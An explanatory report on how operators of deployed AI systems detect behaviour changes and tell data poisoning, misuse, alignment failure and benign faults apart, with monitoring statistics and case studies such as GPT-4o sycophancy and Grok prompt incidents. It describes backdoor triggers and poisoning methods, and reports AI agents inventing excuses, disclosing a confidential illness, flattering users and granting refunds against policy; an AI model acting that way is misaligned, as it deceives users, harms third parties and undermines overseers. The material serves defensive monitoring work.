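# Telling data poisoning, misuse and alignment failure apart in the monitoring data of deployed AI systems

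## What do deployed AI systems record, and what can cause a sudden change?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means recording what it does while people use it and searching those records for unusual behaviour. The practice comes from ordinary software, which engineers have long monitored for errors and slowdowns. AI systems also need monitoring because the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that tests in controlled settings before release cannot account for what happens in real use.

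The records kept on a deployed AI system are called telemetry. They include inputs, outputs, calls to outside tools, network traffic, account data, the numbers a model computes internally (its activations) and, for machines that act in the physical world, sensor readings. Operators compare new behaviour with a baseline, the record of normal behaviour. An anomaly is an observation, or a group of observations, that would be improbable if the baseline still described the system.

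An operator can usually learn little more from an alarm than that something changed. Someone may have corrupted the model's training data, a customer may be abusing the system, the model may be acting against its developers' intentions without being attacked, or a server may have the wrong setting. Attribution means determining which cause, and which actor, produced the anomaly.

### The path of a request

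In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. An agent here is a language model that can call programs, known as tools, to look things up or take actions.

A developer first trains the model, using software that adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the output fits the training data. Later rounds of training use smaller sets of example conversations, or reward answers that people rate highly. The shop usually does not take part in training. It rents the finished model, writes a system prompt (standing instructions, such as a rule to refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery), chooses some settings, and connects the model to its help pages, order database and payment tool.

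A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The application joins this message to the system prompt, a search component called a retriever adds the help page on returns, and the model receives everything as one text, so words from any of these sources can steer it. The model cannot move money itself, so it writes a structured request that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes a reply. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such agents, describes the cycle as planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the stored state, repeated until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a similar path into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final response, and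 lists the records that would help expose each threat.

### What the logs contain

How much of this the shop keeps depends on its logging software. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that programs emit, is a fair guide to common practice, although its rules for AI are still in development. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models, retrievers and tools, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. Both distinguish fields that software should normally fill in from fields that an operator has to switch on.

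| Step | Normally in the log | In the log only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the model | Model requested and model that answered, settings, length of input and output, errors, conversation identifier | System prompt, customer's messages, model's reply |
| Retrieval | Identifier of the document collection, errors | Search text, documents found |
| Tool call | Name of the tool, call identifier, errors | Arguments (such as the amount of a refund), result |
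| Agent as a whole | Name and version of the agent | System prompt, messages |

With default settings, the log of the kettle conversation therefore contains a call to the refund tool, but not the amount, the customer's words, or the help page that the agent had read. OpenTelemetry's reasons for leaving out message content are that it is sensitive and often bulky, storage costs money, and regulation may restrict what a company keeps and who may look at it. An investigator can notice a surge by counting calls to the refund tool, but needs the content to explain it. The list of fields for a model call also leaves out the customer's account. An investigator has to match conversation identifiers with the shop's account records to find out who was behind a run of refunds, and look up the amounts in the payment ledger.

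Zhang and colleagues want operators to keep many more records, including the origin and digital fingerprint of each retrieved document, every write to the agent's long-term memory and its author, every configuration change, and every change to the registry from which servers load the model. An investigator can use these records to compare the dates of changes. If refunds jumped on Tuesday and somebody replaced the returns page on Monday night, the new page is a possible cause, but the timing doesn't prove it. The records can also be false. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding assistant that picks software libraries by their past success rate, and an attacker who feeds it invented failures for the secure ones.

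A company that rents a model normally sees neither its activations nor its training data. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to study such gaps. They found practitioners complaining that logs are scattered across many machines, that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information, and that activity logs are full of personal data that nobody may legally share without consent. Nobody has counted how often each of these problems makes an investigation fail.

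### Where the four causes enter

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data, or of the documents it retrieves, to change its behaviour. The attacker does not need to use the system. In Dehghantanha's scheme, the attacker may be the author of a web page that the agent reads, a supplier who tampers with a model or plug-in before the operator installs it, or an insider with access to the document store. Some published datasets are lists of links, which can make them cheap to poison. An attacker who buys expired web addresses on the list controls what people later download from those addresses. NSA (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies, puts the price at about $1,000 in many instances and $60 in some.

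Systems that keep learning after release can still be poisoned. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI travel agent that learns from star ratings, where a network of fake accounts gives five stars whenever the agent picks a particular fraudulent provider. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. By this definition, a help page with hidden instructions also counts as poisoned, although Zhang and colleagues classify it as prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a model's input.

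Misuse occurs when a person uses a working model for a purpose its operator forbids. It arrives with the user's input, and everything upstream of that input can be unchanged. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* gives the example of a Chevrolet dealership in California whose chatbot was manipulated. Misuse is hard to identify in practice because logs do not record a user's purpose. Rao and colleagues point out that even Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, cannot determine what a user meant by a request.

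Alignment failure is behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended and that arises from the model's training. Much poisoning also originates in training, but in an alignment failure no attacker has tampered with anything. The training rewarded something slightly different from what the developer wanted, or the model applied something it learned to situations where it does not fit. Cyber-security agencies have begun to treat this as a subject of its own. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, which six agencies from five countries wrote, covers risks from the behaviour of agents as well as threats to them.

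A recent test by the firm Vals AI illustrates such behaviour. In a simulation of up to twelve weeks, six AI assistants were told to recover a £350 train fare after the deadline for claims had passed. According to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the passenger could not complete her bank's identity checks. Fable 5.1 found her mother's illness in a confidential email and disclosed it to five organisations. The instruction did not ask for lies, but it did say to try everything, whatever it took, which makes the results harder to interpret. Each model also ran only once.

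The definition does not require the model to have a goal, hidden or otherwise. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a company that makes programming software, told a developer that subscriptions were limited to one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that no such limit existed. This would count as an alignment failure too, if the model invented the limit rather than getting it from a stray document or setting.

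The remaining cause is a benign fault, which is a software bug, configuration error, product update or drift that changes behaviour without an attack or an alignment failure. Drift is a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, that nobody intended as an attack. A fault can enter at any step. PYMNTS reports that the British parcel firm DPD took its chatbot down after an update led it to swear at a customer. In an example from the NSA, a data feed switches from miles to kilometres and the model continues to treat the numbers as miles.

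### One surge in refunds, four explanations

Suppose the shop's agent normally grants 40 refunds per thousand conversations, and on a Tuesday it grants 200.

Perhaps a fraudster added doctored conversations to the agent's latest training data. In each, the customer mentions a "loyalty review" and immediately gets a refund. On Tuesday the fraudster's associates start using the phrase, which triggers the backdoor, and the agent refunds them.

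Alternatively, the training data might be clean. On Monday evening, somebody posted a story about a ruined birthday present on a forum, and hundreds of people copied it because it persuades the agent nearly every time. This is misuse, but it would look much like the backdoor even in the full text of every conversation, because many accounts would be using the same wording.

The surge might also happen without any customer tricking the agent. On Tuesday the developer switched the shop to a new version of the model, whose training had rewarded high satisfaction scores. Refunds please people, so the agent now grants them to anyone who complains. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) describes a real agent that began approving refunds against company policy after one of them earned a glowing review. Amla's employer sells AI consulting, and the account doesn't name the company involved. It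 also begins with a customer persuading the agent to grant the first refund, so it is at best a mixed case.

Finally, on Tuesday the order database may have started sending the current date instead of the delivery date. Every purchase would then appear to fall within the 30-day limit, and the agent would be applying the shop's policy correctly to wrong dates.

In the default log, all four causes appear as a fivefold rise in calls to the refund tool. Who notices the rise first may depend on how the company divides the monitoring work. Rao and colleagues put drift under functionality monitoring, and misuse and deceptive behaviour by models under security monitoring.

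### What each diagnosis calls for

The shop can limit its losses before it knows the cause by capping refunds or having a clerk approve each one. What it should do next depends on the cause. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly, and a single plan probably won't work for all four causes.

Fixing poisoning requires clean data and, if the corruption has reached the weights, retraining. The NSA advises developers to clean their data before every round of training. It also mentions adding good examples until they outnumber the bad, but this works only during training, so it can't fix an existing model. If the corruption is in a help page, the shop can delete the page without changing the model.

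Misuse calls for action against accounts and perhaps tighter limits on what the refund tool can pay out. Closing accounts won't stop an alignment failure, because the model will treat the next polite customer the same way. The developer has to change the training, and until then the operator can withdraw the model or go back to the previous version. A fault needs a repair, which is probably small in the shop's case. For drift, the usual repair is to update the model with current data.

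A wrong diagnosis causes further harm. If the shop mistakes the faulty date for misuse, it closes the accounts of customers who did nothing wrong. If it mistakes the backdoor for a fault, it may change a setting, see refunds fall because the fraudsters have paused, and leave the backdoor in place. What the shop owes its customers may not depend on the diagnosis. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars over a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. PYMNTS interprets the ruling as making companies liable whether or not anyone intended the false statement.

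### Did behaviour change, who or what acted, and why?

It helps to keep these questions separate because they require different records. To establish that the agent's behaviour changed, the shop needs a baseline and a statistical test, since an agent whose output varies from run to run will occasionally grant an unjustified refund even when nothing has changed. Operators do not always have a baseline, and the question of whether anyone had established one came up in the NIST workshops.

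Finding out who or what acted means tracing the surge to a customer's account, the author of a help page, an engineer who altered a database export, or the model itself. This relies mostly on account records and change histories, which may not show why the surge happened. The shop might know that refunds rose fivefold and went to 300 accounts without knowing whether the account holders were cheating or had asked in good faith and were paid because of a fault.

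When the reason for a model's behavior lies in its training, much of the evidence does too. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without any failed. A company that rents its model usually has no samples of the training data either.

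## How does a monitor detect that behaviour has changed?

To find out whether its agent has changed, the online shop has to turn its records into numbers and work out how often it would see numbers like Tuesday's if nothing had changed. The right calculation depends on the kind of anomaly.

### Odd outputs, odd sequences and shifted distributions

Some outputs are odd on their own. If the agent swears at a customer or refunds £9,000 for a kettle, a simple rule or a classifier can flag the output without comparing it to other conversations.

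A sequence of actions can be odd even when each step is normal. For example, the agent might change the email address on an account, reset the password, and refund an old order to a new card. The shop allows all of these and the agent does each of them every day, but together they look like an account takeover. A monitor that scores each step separately will miss this. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, therefore proposes treating the whole interaction, including retrieved material and the responses of users and tools, as the unit of analysis. For agents, Dehghantanha suggests measures that an operator can compute from the record of a run, such as the rates of unsafe actions and of actions outside the agent's role.

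Each conversation in the refund surge might look ordinary, but the distribution (how often each kind of output occurs) has changed, with refunds rising from 40 to 200 per thousand conversations. Most statistical work on monitoring deals with such shifts, although an average can hide a rare event, such as a backdoor whose trigger appears in one conversation in a million.

### How text becomes numbers

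Counting is the simplest method. An operator can count calls to each tool, the length of outputs, or refusals, although counting refusals requires the text of the replies, which the default log leaves out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, uses such outcomes to measure drift between two versions of a system. The operator sends both versions the same requests, sorts each response by type (answered, declined to answer, passed to a human, authorised an action), and computes the share of requests for which the type differs. If the type differs for 30 of 1,000 saved requests, the drift is 0.03, and the operator can inspect those 30. The measure does not show whether the new outcomes are worse, and it misses answers that have become wrong, because they are still sorted as "answered".

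Other measures require something to read the text. A classifier trained on labelled examples might give each output a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A judge model is a language model that grades outputs according to written instructions. The operator can track the average score, or choose a cut-off and flag the outputs above it. If the shop rents the judge and the provider updates it, the scores can change even though the agent has stayed the same.

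Embeddings let a monitor track topics without anyone deciding in advance which ones matter. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, group the embeddings of baseline texts into clusters and record the share of texts in each. They then assign each new text to the nearest cluster and compare the new shares with the old using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that is zero when the shares are identical. Across three datasets, using more than six to ten clusters did little to improve sensitivity. The choice of embedding model also mattered, and the older method Word2Vec performed poorly. At the shop, a cluster of messages about presents might grow on the day of the forum post. Texts on a wholly new topic, however,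 still go into the nearest old cluster.

An activation probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes the model's internal numbers (its activations) as input instead of its text. A developer runs the model on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, records the activations at one layer, and fits weights that separate the two groups. The probe then scores each new output. It may detect something that the text does not reveal, but its scores are reliable only if the labelled examples resemble real use, and a new version of the model may need a new probe. Xie recommends building monitoring on observable records first and treating internal data as an optional extra, because it is specific to each model and often unavailable. The shop, which rents its model, can use a probe only if the provider runs it.

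### Comparing two batches

The shop can use these numbers to compare a batch of recent conversations with a baseline batch. A two-sample test assesses whether two batches could plausibly come from the same distribution.

The permutation test is probably the easiest to follow. The shop takes 1,000 conversations from a normal day, with 40 refunds, and 1,000 from Tuesday, with 200. It pools all 2,000, splits them at random into two new groups of 1,000, and records the difference in refunds between the groups. It repeats this 10,000 times. If nothing had changed on Tuesday, the real difference of 160 would look like a typical random one. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least that large, and here it would be practically zero. If refunds had risen from 40 to only 48, more than four in ten random splits would have produced a difference at least as large, and the shop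 would have no reason to suspect a change.

The procedure works with any measure of difference. *You've Changed* (2025) uses another common test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and so can detect a change in a feature's spread even when its average stays the same. The test could distinguish between the six models in the study, five from OpenAI and one from Meta, using simple linguistic and psychological features of their text. Maximum mean discrepancy needs only a measure of how similar two items are. If pairs of texts from the same batch are on average more alike than pairs from different batches, the batches differ. Flynn and Yoo (2019) explain this method in detail in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*.

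These tests suit a single decision. A shop that runs one every morning and raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5% will get a false alarm about every 20 days. It also has to wait for a full batch, and a small, lasting change may never stand out in any one batch.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence as it arrives. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and its first use was in industrial quality control. The operator specifies two distributions: the baseline, and the changed behaviour that the test should catch. For each new output *x*, the monitor divides the probability of *x* under the changed distribution, *f*₁(*x*), by its probability under the baseline, *f*₀(*x*), and takes the logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio is positive if the output fits the change better and negative if it fits the baseline better. The monitor adds it to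 a running total *S*:

S = max(0, S + log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

The monitor raises an alarm when the total *S* reaches a threshold *h*. *S* never drops below zero. Otherwise, months of normal behaviour would build up a large negative total, and a real change would have to cancel all of it before *S* could start rising towards *h*.

Suppose a classifier normally flags 0.2% of the agent's outputs, and the shop wants to know if the rate doubles to 0.4%. A flagged output is twice as probable after the change, so it adds ln(0.004/0.002), about 0.693, to the running total *S*. An unflagged output is slightly less probable, so it subtracts about 0.0020. Cancelling one flagged output therefore takes roughly 346 unflagged ones. At the baseline rate, flags arrive once in 500 outputs on average, so *S* keeps falling back to zero. At the doubled rate they arrive once in 250 on average, which leaves too few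 unflagged outputs between flags to cancel each one, so *S* climbs.

Flynn and Yoo prove that the mean gap between false alarms is at least *e* to the power *h*. With *h* = 13.8, this is about a million outputs. The delay is roughly *h* divided by the average gain per output after the change, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here the gain is 0.004 × 0.693 − 0.996 × 0.0020, or about 0.00077, so detection takes about 18,000 outputs. By then the log holds about 72 flagged outputs, compared with 36 at the baseline rate. A second term in their upper bound on the delay, which allows for random variation, adds about 3,200 outputs here.

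If the shop's agent produces 1,000 outputs a day, detection takes 18 days and false alarms are years apart. A service with a million outputs a day would detect the same change within half an hour, but would have false alarms about once a day. It could make them about ten times rarer by adding 2.3 to the threshold *h*, which would delay detection by only 3,000 outputs.

A cleverer test would not help much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms have to be very rare. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the intuition. Each output after the change supplies a certain average amount of evidence, and an alarm that is wrong only once in a million outputs requires ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, units of it. The delay is long because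 the change is small, and larger changes show up much sooner at the same threshold:

| Change to detect | A case adds | A non-case subtracts | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs rise from 0.2% to 0.4% | 0.693 | 0.0020 | 18,000 outputs |
| Flagged outputs rise from 0.2% to 2% | 2.303 | 0.018 | 490 outputs |
| Refunds rise from 4% to 20% of conversations | 1.609 | 0.182 | 80 conversations |

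All this assumes that the operator knows both distributions. If the shop sets the test for a rise to 0.4% and the rate rises only to 0.3%, the average gain per output is about a tenth of what it would be at 0.4%, and detection takes several times as long. For data richer than a yes-or-no flag, nobody may be able to write down the distributions. Flynn and Yoo instead use maximum mean discrepancy to compare each pair of new observations with a pair from a store of baseline samples, and accumulate the results, so the operator doesn't have to describe the change in advance. In their example, the spread of a stream of numbers doubles at observation 200. The standard test raises an alarm at observation 212 and their version at 225, though they used different thresholds and show only one run of each.

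In Itkin's experiment, detectors were much slower than the theoretical limit at noticing when a language model starts making things up. The experiment used 2,700 generated texts, of which 943 contained an invention. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors needed 11 to 13 tokens for the inventions they caught, and at that setting every detector missed more than two thirds. Most of the gap came from the score that went into the test, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the underlying features. An operator with a slow monitor would therefore probably gain more from a better classifier than from a better formula for the test.

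### Auditing a model for behavioural shift

A developer who keeps training a model after its safety evaluation, or a regulator who certified it and can only query it, may want to compare the current model with the old one. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for both situations. Both models answer the same prompts, and a function scores each answer between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity.

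The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the two models behave differently. A small neural network, written φ, converts scores into stakes, and it learns only from earlier prompts. After each prompt, the test multiplies the gambler's money by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where *b* is the old model's score and *b′* the current model's. If the models behave alike, no pattern that the network finds will last, and the gambler does not gain on average. If they differ, the network learns which scores are more typical of which model, and the winnings compound.

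For a 5% error level, the auditor declares a change once the gambler, who starts with one unit, has 20. In a game with no average gain, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop at any time, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole audit is still at most 5%. CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, and the operator controls only how long that takes on average.

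The tolerance parameter, ε, lets the auditor ignore small differences; with ε = 0, any difference counts. Dividing by *e* to the power ε makes every bet slightly unfavourable, so only a difference larger than ε yields a profit in the long run.

In the toxicity study, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral), saving ten altered versions of each. Tests with up to 2,000 prompts per run detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and versions that differed more took fewer prompts to detect. Comparing an original model with itself produced false alarms in less than 5% of runs over 4,000 prompts.

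They also trained Llama 3 further on five groups of ordinary tasks, and its average toxicity rose. One version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, became more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. To choose a tolerance, ε, the researchers measured how far Llama 3's scores moved when they changed only the sampling settings, which control the randomness of its output, and got 0.0038. With similarly low tolerances, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. Detection fell as they raised ε towards the true size of each change.

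For translation, they set the tolerance to how much Llama 3's scores change when a few worked examples are added to the prompt. They compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. This was an easy case, since Aya is a different model, not an update of Llama 3.

The error guarantee follows from the mathematics, so it should carry over to larger and newer models. The number of prompts needed may differ, because it depends on the size of the behaviour change and the quality of the score. Deception has no dependable score yet. Richter and colleagues also caution that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary test prompts may never trigger.

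### Detecting changes behind an unchanged name

A company that rents a model may not know when there is a change to audit. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that a provider makes without disclosing what changed and when. The provider may have altered the weights, the system prompt, a safety classifier, the retrieval component, or the rules that route requests to different models. The paper examined nine providers and found that none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. Only two published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through several versions.

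*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Customers may be slow to notice such changes. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers began reporting changes in GPT-4 on forums in March 2023, about a week after the changes began, and no production monitor had raised an alarm.

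Researchers have since made outside checks much cheaper. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed the problem as a two-sample test on the responses from two interfaces, or from one interface at two times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares token probabilities, which are more informative than the responses. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers repeatedly send the letter "x" and ask for one token back, then run a permutation test on the average log probabilities. On deliberately altered copies of five small models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the earlier response-based test.

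They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the providers can say how many were real. The study reports inquiries to four providers, of which two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints available through the OpenRouter gateway supplied.

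A later method needs only the text of the response. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts tiny numerical variations in the servers make it alternate between the two. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model stops giving one of the two tokens. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one.

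Resellers' customers have a related worry, that they are being sold a cheaper model as an expensive one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses providers who secretly serve a compressed copy of an open model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model has its own stable pattern of right answers and repeatable wrong ones. Their audit caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, which are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in ten. In the field, 7 of 28 endpoints did not match the models they were supposed to serve. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the auditor has recorded reference answers.

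A more sensitive test can detect changes that don't matter to the customer. In one case, the log-probability method detected what was probably only a superficial edit to how the provider converts tokens into text. It makes sense to run a very sensitive test often and, when it raises an alarm, to run a slower test of the behaviour that the customer cares about.

### What the tests assume

Every method in this section compares new behaviour with a baseline, so the baseline has to be stable and the operator has to know how noisy it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises a comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version gave different answers to repeated questions 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A monitor that treats every changed answer as a change in the model would therefore constantly raise false alarms.

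Agents that learn from use have no fixed baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes simulations of groups of agents that exchange information about a changing world. A monitor raised an alarm whenever a summary of the group's behaviour strayed too far from its past average. When that average was fixed at the start, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A moving average prevented most of these, but the monitor could then miss a harmful change that was slow enough, because the average moved with it. Helm and colleagues conjecture that any monitor faces this trade-off.

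The traffic has to be comparable too. Suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of the shop's replies about ordinary orders and 1.1% of its replies to complaints. When complaints make up 10% of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.2%. If they rise to 30% after Christmas, the overall rate becomes 0.4%. The CUSUM example was set up to catch this change, but here the agent still treats each kind of message as it did before. The shop can avoid this false alarm by monitoring complaints separately. A fixed set of test prompts, which *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses to follow endpoints over time, removes the problem but covers only the behaviour that those prompts bring out.

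The simple form of CUSUM also treats each output as independent of the last, but Xie points out that users in real conversations react to earlier answers. In the worked example, one angry customer might cause 20 flagged outputs in a row, which would add 13.86 to *S* and set off the alarm.

### Why a test result does not identify the cause

A CUSUM test on refunds uses only the refund count, so even when the assumptions hold, it would raise an alarm after about the same number of conversations whichever of the four explanations for the refund surge was correct. Similarly, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues state that the log-probability method cannot distinguish a change of infrastructure from an update to the model.

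Passing a test is no more informative about the cause. Suppose the shop sends its model the same 500 test messages every morning. The copied forum story and the faulty delivery dates would not affect the answers, and neither would the backdoor unless one of the messages mentioned a "loyalty review", so the test would probably pass on the Tuesday of the surge in all three cases. It would probably fail if the provider had switched to the new version of the model, but it could also fail if an attacker had poisoned the model more broadly or after a harmless change to the servers. If the model already had a backdoor or an alignment failure when the shop recorded its baseline, the old and new answers would match.

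In 2025, the behaviour of the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X changed three times because someone had deployed a modified system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that the company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A customer could have detected each change by comparing Grok's answers before and after, but would have needed the company's internal records to tell whether a rogue employee or a bad update had caused it.

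## Does a sudden change point to an attack?

Refunds at the online shop rose fivefold in a day. In the joint NSA guidance of May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies treat the speed of such a change as a clue to its cause. They consider drift more likely when a model's performance changes slowly, and an attempt to compromise the model more likely when it changes abruptly and dramatically.

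They reason that drift follows the outside world, which mostly changes gradually. Accuracy at first falls by amounts too small to worry anyone, and the losses build up if nobody updates the model. Attackers often want a large effect soon, so they cause a jump in the inputs or outputs.

The rule covers only two causes because the guidance is about data security. It leaves out software releases, wrong settings and badly designed training rewards. Drift can also be sudden, even in the agencies' own examples. A data feed can switch from miles to kilometres overnight. A merger can just as quickly lead employees to open files they never used before, and a security model then wrongly flags them as intruders.

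Several AI companies have published accounts of what went wrong when their models' behaviour changed, so we can check the rule against real cases.

### Sudden changes without an attacker

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April.

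OpenAI's tests before release had missed the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Flattery tends to please people, so sycophancy may look like an improvement in a satisfaction score. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released it.

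The cause was in the training, which rewards responses according to several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said in a shorter notice earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. This was an alignment failure, and it reached users within about a day.

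If a group of dishonest accounts had flooded OpenAI with thumbs-up ratings for flattery, users might have received much the same model on the same day. When the cause lies in training, the developer's release schedule determines how quickly users see the effect. The same is true of an attack on Wikipedia that the agencies describe. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before a copy is made, and the text stays in the copy even if editors soon remove it from the site. Researchers estimated that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Any effect on a chatbot would appear only after a developer had trained on the copy and released the result, perhaps months later.

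The second sudden change came from a fault in ordinary code. On 8 July 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot had added obsolete instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. Employees noticed bad replies in the morning, and the company switched the bot off that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. xAI's full statement, reposted on the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies*, describes evaluations before every release and monitoring by technical staff, so the update got through the evaluations and ran for hours despite the monitoring.

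xAI looked for the cause using ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the behaviour persists. It identified three of the added instructions as the main causes: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, the bot therefore produced more of it. Users also exploited this, and xAI gave increased abuse as its reason for switching the bot off. The rise in hateful replies was thus a benign fault, meaning that nobody had planned it, combined with misuse.

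### A sudden change that someone made on purpose

The agencies' rule works better for an incident two months earlier. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary and the number of times HBO has renamed its streaming service. Users posted screenshots, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the replies.

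According to xAI's statement, quoted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning and bypassed the usual code review. xAI promised a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours, that many of the replies were deleted, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

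So the change was abrupt and deliberate, as the rule would predict, but it is less clear whether it was an attack. xAI didn't name the person or publish the exact wording, and VentureBeat could not say whether it was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment. In a similar incident in February 2025, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that, according to an xAI engineer, the employee had thought the instruction would help. A change record can identify the account that made an edit, but establishing the person's motive usually requires other evidence.

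The agencies' rule is meant to separate drift from data poisoning, but the person who edited Grok's prompt changed its instructions and left its training data alone. Investigators who correctly suspected tampering could still have searched the training data and found nothing.

Grok's own explanations did not help identify the cause either. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea, and later told another user that a rogue employee had changed its prompts. A chatbot does not normally have access to its operator's change records, and Grok may have been repeating what people on X were saying.

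### Slow changes that were not drift

In August 2025, complaints about Anthropic's Claude models built up over several weeks. The first reports looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company began investigating late in the month, once complaints had become frequent and persistent enough. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to three bugs, each of which began on a particular day.

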